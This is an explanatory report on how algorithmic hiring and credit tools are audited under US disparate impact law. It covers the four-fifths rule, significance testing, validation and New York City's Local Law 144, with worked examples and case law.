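# Algorithmic fairness auditing without disparate impact liability

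## Disparate impact law and why auditors adopted it

Algorithmic fairness auditing tests automated decision tools for differences between groups, such as Black and white applicants. Employers use these tools to sort job applications, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit and at what price. In the United States, auditors have taken most of their measurements from one legal doctrine, disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group (people who share a legally protected trait, such as race, sex or age) and the employer or lender cannot adequately justify it. Nobody has to prove intent. Federal agencies have been withdrawing from the doctrine since April 2025, so it matters which parts of an audit depend on it.

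### What the tools do

A hiring screener takes in data about each applicant, such as a résumé, answers to a questionnaire and sometimes a test result. A model, usually fitted to records of past applicants or employees, turns the data into a score that predicts something the employer cares about, such as a good performance rating. The employer then applies a cut-off. For example, it might interview only applicants who score above 70 and reject the rest, often before a person has read their applications. Some employers instead take the top 50 scores, so the cut-off depends on who applies.

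A credit model does the same job with mostly financial inputs, such as payment history, existing debt and income. It estimates the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. A lender might approve everyone whose estimated chance of default is under 5% and charge more as the estimate rises, so the score can determine the price of a loan as well as whether it is approved.

Neither kind of tool normally takes race or sex as an input, but group differences still appear in the output. Some inputs correlate with group membership, the records used to build the model may reflect earlier biased decisions, and groups may differ in the outcome the model predicts. Each of these causes can produce the same gap.

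### One power station, two kinds of discrimination

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact. One employer, Duke Power, provided an example of each in 1965. The facts come from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate impact doctrine.

Until July 2, 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River station in North Carolina only in the Labor Department, where the highest wage was lower than the lowest wage in the other four operating departments. This was disparate treatment, which became illegal that day when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect.

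The company dropped the racial rule and made a high school diploma a condition of transfer out of Labor. New employees who wanted a job outside Labor also had to reach set scores on two aptitude tests. A few months later the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. It applied these requirements to Black and white workers alike, and the Court of Appeals found no racial purpose behind them. But in 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests. Neither pair of figures covered Duke Power's own applicants, the group a modern auditor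 would want data on.

The Supreme Court ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company's good faith was no defence, even though it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Court looked for a link between the requirements and the jobs, and found little. Duke Power had adopted the requirements without meaningful study because, a vice president testified, it thought they would generally improve the workforce. White employees without a diploma who had started before the diploma rule still performed satisfactorily and won promotions at close to their share of the white workforce.

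But the Court also wrote that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants, and that tests remained lawful as long as they measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

In today's terms, Duke Power's job requirements were a very small screening model. It had two or three inputs and a test cut-off near the national median for high school graduates, which alone would have excluded about half of them. The Court's reasoning would have been the same had a computer marked the tests, and this is much of why a doctrine about diploma and test requirements transferred so easily to software.

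### The three-step test

*Griggs* put the burden of justifying a requirement on the employer. In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court lightened that burden in *Wards Cove*, a dispute over jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries. Under that decision, the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the whole test into Title VII. The test, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, is as follows.

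1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff must show that one specific practice of the employer, such as a test or a diploma rule, produces a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it fails, the plaintiff wins.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating that another practice would serve the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

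A plaintiff must name the practice that causes the disparity, and cannot simply point to an unbalanced workforce. This requirement matters more for a scoring model than it did for a diploma rule. If the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the process as a single practice. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs seems a good candidate for this exception. A hiring pipeline with a résumé filter, then a scored video interview, then a human decision probably does not qualify, since an employer can count who passes each stage.

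The burden of proof matters too. Because the employer must persuade the court on business necessity, it needs its evidence ready before anyone sues.

The rule on alternatives is the least settled of the three. Congress tied it to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*, and did not specify how much accuracy an employer must give up to shrink a disparity. It is also unclear when an employer has refused an alternative it never looked for.

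The same statute forbids reading Title VII to require preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance, and employers cannot use business necessity as a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

### Where the doctrine sits in each law

The doctrine reaches hiring, housing and credit by different routes, and it is much easier to dislodge from some than from others.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991. Whether the original 1964 text included it is disputed. *Griggs* relied on a clause that bars employers from classifying workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" them because of race. Justice Thomas has argued that the words "because of" require a motive, and that the EEOC, rather than Congress, invented the doctrine. His textual argument about 1964 is serious, but the 1991 Act makes it mostly of historical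 interest for Title VII.

Opponents now argue about the Constitution and how to read the 1991 text. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the statute reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), that the standard is in the statute's express language and is consistent with equal protection. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employers can still face liability unless Congress or the courts remove the standard from Title VII.

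**Housing, including mortgages.** The Fair Housing Act of 1968 (FHA) has no such passage. The Supreme Court read the doctrine into it by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a case about where Texas steered tax credits for low-income housing. The majority's reasoning had three parts:

- The FHA makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Those words, like the "otherwise adversely affect" of Title VII, describe a result and not a state of mind.
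- By 1988 all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had accepted disparate impact claims under the FHA. Congress amended the statute that year and left the key wording alone.
- The 1988 amendments added exemptions, one of them for landlords who turn away people with drug-dealing convictions, that would have been pointless if the FHA covered only intentional discrimination.

The Court held that a statistical disparity is not enough by itself to establish liability. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and defendants must have room to explain the valid interest their policy serves. Justice Kennedy wrote that without these safeguards, defendants might resort to racial quotas, which would raise constitutional problems. An agency cannot undo this holding by repealing its FHA regulations.

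**Other credit.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers cards, car loans and business credit as well as mortgages, and disparate impact had its weakest legal basis here. The doctrine rested mainly on Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the statute. From 1977 the regulation stated that, according to the legislative history, Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The official commentary cited a Senate report and a House report. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, replaced that passage with one stating the opposite. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, describes the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

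The bureau argues that ECOA lacks the kind of effects-based language the Court found in other statutes. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes the bureau's further argument that the old rule relied "explicitly and solely" on legislative history. NCLC answers that ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" follows the language of *Griggs*, that Congress modeled the ban on that decision, and that Congress repeatedly amended ECOA without changing the doctrine.

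The bureau seems right that ECOA has no counterpart to the FHA's "otherwise make unavailable", but that doesn't settle whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The FHA's own lending section also lacks the phrase and only bans discriminating "because of" race, yet the Court in *Inclusive Communities* counted that section in support of disparate impact liability. The Court had stronger evidence there, since the section contains one of the 1988 exemptions, and an exemption that presupposes the doctrine is better evidence than amendments that merely left it alone. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so neither the new rule nor the one it replaced would bind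 them.

The same lender can therefore face different federal rules for different products. The bureau's change has the greatest effect on credit cards, personal loans and car finance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), while residential mortgages remain subject to disparate impact liability under the FHA and state laws are unaffected.

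### From legal steps to audit tasks

Each step of the test corresponds to something an analyst can do with data.

| Legal step | Who must prove it under Title VII | Audit task |
|---|---|---|
| A specific practice causes a disparity | Plaintiff | Compare selection rates between groups |
| Business necessity | Employer | Validate the tool against job performance (for credit, repayment) |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff | Search for a comparable model with a smaller disparity |

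The auditor computes each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the favorable outcome, and divides one group's rate by another's. If a screener passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 0.6. The four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An audit that stops there covers only one of the three steps in a disparate impact analysis, and covers it incompletely, because the ratio does not establish which part of the process produced the gap.

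**Necessity becomes validation**, which means gathering evidence that the tool measures or predicts job performance. By 1970, as the Court noted in *Griggs*, the EEOC's guidelines already required data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 built detailed standards on that idea. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel now regards their validation process as "incomprehensible" and far beyond anything in Title VII. Validation is usually easier in lending, because repayment is a clearer outcome to predict than job performance.

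In 1971, proposing a less discriminatory alternative meant devising another test and trying it on people. With a statistical model, a developer can train hundreds of versions with different inputs or settings and look for one that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. The outcome of a case can depend on how close the two models' performance must be. The old commentary to Regulation B referred to a business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Read strictly, that would rule out, as an alternative, a model that halves the disparity but is slightly less accurate.

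Auditors adopted disparate impact doctrine largely because it suits the data they have. A model has no motive to examine, but it leaves a complete record of scores and decisions, and disparate impact is the branch of discrimination law in which outcomes are evidence. The companies that would have to defend a tool in court also had a reason to pay for audits in advance.

Other common audit tasks have no root in the three steps:

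- **Counterfactual tests**, in which an auditor changes only a signal of a protected trait, such as the name on a résumé, and checks whether the decision changes. These look for disparate treatment, so their legal footing does not depend on disparate impact.
- **Comparisons of error rates**, for example the share of people in each group who would have repaid a loan but whom the model rejected. Statisticians and computer scientists supplied these measures. A litigant might use them as evidence, but no step of the test requires them.
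- **Calibration checks**, which establish whether a predicted 5% risk of default means 5% in every group. They overlap with validation, but a tool can be valid overall and still misjudge one group.
- **Explanations of individual decisions.** For credit these answer to ECOA's rules on adverse action notices, in which a lender tells a rejected applicant why. The CFPB left those rules in place in 2026.
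- **Checks on security, data quality and drift** (the decay of a model's accuracy as conditions change), which belong to ordinary quality control.

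## The adverse impact ratio and its statistics

A bias audit of a hiring tool usually starts with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two rates were equal.

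The adverse impact ratio is easy to calculate, but people disagree about how far below 1 is too far, whether chance could explain the shortfall, and whom to count.

### The rule in the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which replaced two competing sets of federal guidelines on hiring tests. The EEOC plans to rescind the *Uniform Guidelines* and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

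The four-fifths rule is in section 4D. As the EEOC (2024) prints it in the Code of Federal Regulations, the enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact". They will generally not treat a higher rate as such evidence. The same paragraph then qualifies the rule heavily:

- A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying.
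- A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. It may also not count if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of candidates from the group.
- If the figures point to adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere.
- If an employer has kept no records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

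Under the Guidelines, an employer needs to validate a selection procedure only if the procedure has an adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that validation is technical and expensive, so employers had a strong reason from the start to keep the adverse impact ratio above 0.8.

### Whether the gap could be luck

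The ratio does not account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67. But if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would also have been 0.67, with men at the disadvantage.

A significance test asks how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large if the tool favored neither group. The standard choice for two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test:

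z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck typically produces between groups of those sizes. A z of 2 means that the observed gap is twice the typical chance gap. By convention, analysts call a gap significant when z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, which luck alone would produce about 5% of the time. The chi-squared test, which also appears in court cases, is equivalent when there are only two groups, because its statistic is z squared.

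The z-test relies on an approximation that is unreliable when the counts are small. A common rule is to use Fisher's exact test instead when any of the four expected counts (selected and rejected, for each group) is below five. Fisher's test treats the number of applicants and the number of places as fixed, and calculates the share of all possible ways of filling the places that would give a result at least as lopsided as the actual one.

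In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women, so the ratio is 0.67. But if someone drew four names at random from those 30 applicants, the most likely result would be exactly one woman, which would happen about 42% of the time. The agencies said they would not ask this employer for validation evidence without further information.

### Three invented employers

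Either the ratio or the z-test can flag a disparity that the other does not. The employers below are invented, and group A has the higher selection rate at each.

| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Selection rates | Ratio | z | Ratio below 0.8? | Gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 120 of 400 | 42 of 200 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm | 12 of 40 | 4 of 20 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
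| National retailer | 12,000 of 40,000 | 5,700 of 20,000 | 30% and 28.5% | 0.95 | 3.8 | No | Yes |

At the hospital, the combined selection rate is 162 out of 600, or 27%. The standard error is √[0.27 × 0.73 × (1/400 + 1/200)], or about 0.038, so the gap of 0.09 is 2.3 standard errors. Both tests flag the hospital, and under the Guidelines it would need evidence that its tool is valid.

The small firm has a slightly worse ratio than the hospital, but its gap of 10 percentage points is smaller than the 12 or so that chance typically produces between groups this small. If the firm had picked one more person from group B and one fewer from group A, the ratio would have been 0.91. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is 41% under the z-test and 54% under Fisher's test. These results don't show that the firm's tool is fair, because a test with only 60 applicants would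 miss most real problems. Here, z would not have passed 1.96 unless the firm had selected at most one of the 20 people in group B.

The retailer has the opposite problem. Its gap would arise by chance only about once in 7,000 tries, so something else is almost certainly at work, but the gap is only 1.5 percentage points. Raghavan and Kim warn that, with enough data, these tests pick up small quirks that may not deserve legal action. Still, if group B had been selected at group A's rate, another 300 people would have got through, and it seems wrong to dismiss that automatically. The Guidelines require practical as well as statistical significance, which leaves the question to judgment.

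The result depends on how an auditor combines the tests. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. By that standard, only the hospital shows adverse impact. An auditor who flagged a failure on either test would flag all three.

### Choices that move the ratio

In the three cases, the counts were given. In a real audit, someone has to decide what to count, and those decisions can move the ratio across 0.8 even if no applicant's score changes.

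The cut-off has a large effect on the adverse impact ratio. Suppose group A's scores average 60 and group B's average 57, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 57 | 62% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 60 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 70 | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.47 |

An employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule by lowering its cut-off from 60 to 57. If its managers then worked down the list from the highest score, the applicants admitted by the lower cut-off would be interviewed last, if at all, and the audit might not cover that stage. Raghavan and Kim make a related point about selective employers. Hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants gives a ratio of 0.75, while hiring 90% and 73% gives 0.81, although the disparity in the second process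 denies jobs to far more Black applicants.

When most people pass, the ratio of pass rates can be close to 1 even if one group is rejected much more often. In the EEOC's illustrative example, a rule against hiring people with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies said they would treat this as adverse impact.

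The ratio also depends on the comparison group, because the Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. In another EEOC example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Only the American Indian ratio is below 0.8, since the Hispanic ratio is exactly 0.8, which passes. If the employer also hired 65% of its Asian applicants, the Hispanic ratio would drop to 0.74 and the Black ratio to 0.78, even though the employer hired those groups at the same rates as before.

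The EEOC also told employers that they need not compare combinations of race and sex, since a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Such an impact is still possible. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 40% for each race and each sex, so the ratios for race and sex are both 1. But the ratio for Black women compared with white women or Black men is 0.6.

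It can also be hard to say who applied. The EEOC defines an applicant as someone who has shown an interest in being considered, and it leaves people who withdraw along the way out of the calculation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an online assessment. Ten men and 30 women give up halfway, and the tool passes 45 men and 35 women. Among those who finished, the pass rate is 50% for both sexes. Among those who started, it is 45% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.78. If the assessment itself is driving women away, the rates among those who started are more informative, and the EEOC does say that a standard that disproportionately discourages one group may need justifying. Some tools have no applicants at all. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. The relevant pool might be everyone on the platform, everyone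 in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and the ratio could be different for each.

Finally, pooling several jobs into one calculation can hide a gap or even reverse it, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Here is a small example with two jobs:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
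| Analyst | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 160 of 500 (32%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.56 |

Group B is selected at a significantly lower rate than group A in each job. In the pooled figures its rate is much higher, and an auditor who saw only those figures would report adverse impact against group A, with a ratio of 0.64. This happens because most of group B applied for the warehouse job, which accepts most applicants.

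The Guidelines call for calculating impact separately for each job, so that pooling doesn't hide gaps in individual jobs. An audit of a vendor's tool may pool jobs anyway, since the vendor's data often come from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues found pooled ratios above 0.8 for every racial group at one vendor, while about one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Splitting the data by job leaves fewer applicants in each test, so real gaps are harder to detect. It also means running more tests, which produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs a 5% significance test on 100 jobs where the tool is perfectly fair, about five will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs flagged.

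A hiring process can also be split by stage. Under the Guidelines, the agencies look first at the whole process for a job and usually leave its parts alone if the whole shows no adverse impact. If interviewers offset the gap left by a résumé screener, the agencies may therefore take no action against the employer. But this is a matter of agency discretion, and Title VII still lets a plaintiff challenge a particular practice, such as the screener.

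### What courts have made of 0.8

Courts have generally refused to treat 0.8 as a legal test. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that the four-fifths rule had been criticized on technical grounds and had given courts no more than "a rule of thumb". A federal appeals court had already called it "not legally binding" in *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), and another said in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010) that it had not been "particularly persuasive" as a condition for bringing a case. Raghavan and Kim, who collect these rulings, conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

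Plaintiffs have relied successfully on ratios below 0.8, but when the samples were small, as in *Mems v. City of St. Paul* (2000), a low ratio was not always enough. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is closer to the national retailer's situation. Nearly all Black and white police officers passed the hair test for drugs, so the ratio was far above 0.8. The appeals court still accepted that the statistically significant difference between their pass rates was enough to establish a disparate impact.

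Courts mostly ask for statistical significance, using Fisher's test, the chi-squared test or a similar test, and some also ask whether the difference is big enough to matter in practice. A plaintiff who shows both has completed only the first of the doctrine's three steps. In its guidance on AI selection tools, the EEOC (2023) repeated that the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and does not replace a significance test.

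### How a rule of thumb became a pass mark

Developers need a number they can compute, and many chose a ratio of 0.8. Computer scientists have written algorithms that look for the most accurate model whose ratio stays above that threshold. Raghavan and Kim describe how hiring vendors do much the same by hand with a range of these tests. The vendors compare selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute most to any significant gap, rebuild the model and repeat until the model passes.

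Watkins and Chen (2024) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that researchers took one part of disparate impact law, stripped away its context and presented it as a measure of disparate impact in general. They call this "epistemic trespassing". The practice continues in Barach's (2026) *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, which describes software for auditing hiring tools. Barach calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" and counts any ratio below 0.80 as a failure, but computes the ratio on census income data and criminal defendants' risk scores, neither of which includes job applications.

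Apart from the legal mistake, Raghavan and Kim consider the ratio a poor target. A model that picks people at random passes, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the model predicts anything. The result also depends on the test data. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail on applicants in Atlanta, and a vendor can improve its ratio by adding well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to the data. If the audit uses a significance test, the vendor can use a smaller sample to make a disparity less likely to be statistically significant. When an algorithm enforces the ratio automatically, the developer may never learn what caused the gap or what the alternatives were.

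The Uniform Guidelines made 0.8 the point at which the duty to validate generally begins, and industrial psychologists were checking ratios before putting tests into use long before machine learning developers did the same with models. But a psychologist choosing among three tests has to accept the ratios those tests produce, while a developer can keep retraining a model until its ratio reaches 0.81. Developers can therefore meet the threshold much more easily without fixing anything, which is the best reason to take criticism of it more seriously now than in 1978.

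Some plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the EEOC should abandon the four-fifths rule, partly because courts don't apply it (Law360, *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule*).

The argument for keeping the rule is that a crude standard makes tools comparable if everyone uses it. The agencies knew the rule was rough. They explained in *Questions & Answers* that with modest samples a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference, and that they wanted something practical and easy to administer. The ratio needs only two counts per group, so a buyer or a regulator can check the calculation. Its expected value also doesn't rise with the number of applicants, as z does. By z, the national retailer's tool looks worse than the hospital's (3.8 against 2.3), though its gap is a sixth of the size. Raghavan and Kim concede that the ratio has another advantage because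 it ignores outcome data. If past managers gave one group unfairly low ratings, a check of the tool's accuracy against those ratings could miss the bias, while the selection rates would still show the gap.

This is a good argument for publishing the ratio, but a weaker one for the 0.8 threshold. Two vendors' ratios are comparable only if they come from similar jobs, similar pass rates and the same definition of an applicant. In the cut-off table above, a single tool's ratio ranges from 0.47 to 0.90. Buyers also don't need a threshold to see that 0.93 is better than 0.78. They would learn more from a ratio published with its group sizes, cut-off and data source than from a certificate that the tool had passed.

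## How hiring tools are audited

The adverse impact ratio is one part of a longer audit procedure. The Uniform Guidelines set out most of the steps in 1978 for written tests and interviews, and software auditors still follow them.

### One résumé screener, step by step

In this hypothetical example, an insurance company uses a vendor's résumé screener to hire claims adjusters and customer service representatives. The screener scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and recruiters read only those that score at least 60. The company asks an outside analyst to audit a year of use.

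The analyst first establishes which versions of the tool ran, for which jobs, and what recruiters did with the scores. The vendor can't answer the last question, because each customer sets its own cut-off. The Guidelines apply to anything an employer uses as a basis for a hiring decision, so they cover résumé filters as well as written tests.

The analyst then exports every application for the year, with its score and the applicant's result at each later stage. There are 3,000 applications for claims adjuster jobs. Race and sex come from a voluntary form that recruiters don't see, and 1,000 applicants left the race question blank. Of the rest, 1,200 are white, 400 are Black and 400 belong to other groups. Large employers have such a form partly because the Guidelines call for them to keep records of their hiring by sex, race and ethnicity for each job.

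Next the analyst calculates ratios job by job, as the Guidelines require, and stage by stage. For customer service representatives, Black applicants pass the screener at 95% of the white rate. The figures for claims adjusters are worse:

| Stage | White applicants | Black applicants | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screener | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
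| Hired after passing | 60 of 600 (10%) | 18 of 140 (12.9%) | 1.29 |
| Whole process | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) | 0.90 |

An agency following the Guidelines would usually investigate no further after seeing the 0.90 ratio. But Title VII lets a rejected applicant challenge the screener itself, and the gap at that stage is more than five standard errors. The analyst therefore treats the screener as having an adverse impact for claims adjusters. Under the Guidelines, the company needs evidence that the screener is valid for that job.

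Under the Guidelines, an employer's validity study should include a search for other procedures, or other ways of using the same one, that are "substantially equally valid" and have less adverse impact. Suppose the vendor retrains the model without using the number of months since the applicant's last job. The ratio rises to 0.83, and the correlation between scores and job performance falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The analyst would recommend the change. If the correlation had fallen to 0.18, the Guidelines would not clearly settle the choice, because they set no limit on how much validity an employer must give up.

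The last step is to write a report, which under the Guidelines should include the job analysis, the sample, the results by group and the alternatives the employer considered. Outsiders rarely see these reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that companies have outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings from opponents in court.

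### Three kinds of validation

The Guidelines accept content, criterion-related and construct evidence of validity.

Content validation shows that a procedure is a representative sample of the work. A typing test for a typist is the standard example. Someone analyzes the job, lists its important tasks and checks that the test reproduces them. This is fairly cheap and needs few statistics, but the Guidelines rule it out for procedures meant to measure traits such as intelligence, personality or judgment. A score for how closely a résumé resembles those of successful employees doesn't sample any part of an adjuster's work, so the insurer needs other evidence.

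Criterion-related validation shows a statistical link between scores and some measure of performance, such as supervisors' ratings or sales. The insurer's analyst runs the screener on the résumés of 180 adjusters hired before the company bought the tool, and compares the scores with their latest ratings. The correlation is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and ratings were unrelated, a correlation that strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples, well within the Guidelines' usual 5% standard. The score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. With 40 adjusters, the same correlation would not have been significant, so a small employer often can't run a useful study.

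These studies have weaknesses even when the samples are large. All 180 adjusters had passed the company's earlier hiring process, so their ratings are little guide to how the kind of applicant it rejected would perform. Biased ratings can also hide a tool's bias, so under the Guidelines employers should consider whether supervisors rated fairly. Where the sample is large enough, they should also check whether the same score goes with the same performance in each group. For example, if Black adjusters who scored 55 earned the same ratings as white adjusters who scored 65, a single cut-off of 60 would reject Black applicants who would do the job as well as white applicants who pass.

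Construct validation requires evidence that a procedure measures an underlying trait, such as attention to detail, and that the trait matters for the job. In 1978, the Guidelines described this approach as new to employment, with little supporting literature. Vendors of game-based assessments rely on this kind of reasoning when they say a game measures altruism or willingness to take risks.

Whichever kind an employer chooses, the Guidelines don't accept a vendor's promotional literature, testimonials or a test's popularity as evidence. They let an employer rely on a study done elsewhere if the people in it did substantially the same work.

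### New York City's Local Law 144

Employers do the full audit mainly to prepare for a legal challenge. New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, requires a much smaller audit and requires employers to publish the results.

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Under the city's rules, as DLA Piper summarizes them, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The insurer's screener counts because nobody reads a résumé that scores below 60. If recruiters read every résumé and gave the score no more weight than work experience, the screener would not count. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts.

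A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool within a year before using it, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

If the tool decides who advances, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it only assigns scores, the auditor reports a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scored above the sample median. Either way, the auditor turns the rates into adverse impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The EEOC told employers they could skip the combinations. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and must state how many people had no recorded race or sex.

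Measuring at the median is arbitrary because the ratio changes with the cut-off. For the two groups in the earlier cut-off table, the scoring-rate ratio would be 0.79 if the groups were equally large. An employer that interviews only people who score above 70 would have a ratio of 0.61, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish that number.

The audit also does not have to use data from the employer's own applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, across different jobs. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data.

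Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one that publishes 0.98. The law doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts performance, a search for alternatives, or any figures on age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite interview research according to which industry lobbying helped narrow both the definition of a covered tool and the list of groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting audits disparate impact audits, because disparate impact is the only kind of bias they measure.

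### Who complies

For the 2024 study, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. Wright and colleagues were careful not to call this mass disobedience, because an employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use an AI hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The phrase "null compliance" refers to this ambiguity. Some employers stopped using the tools instead, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

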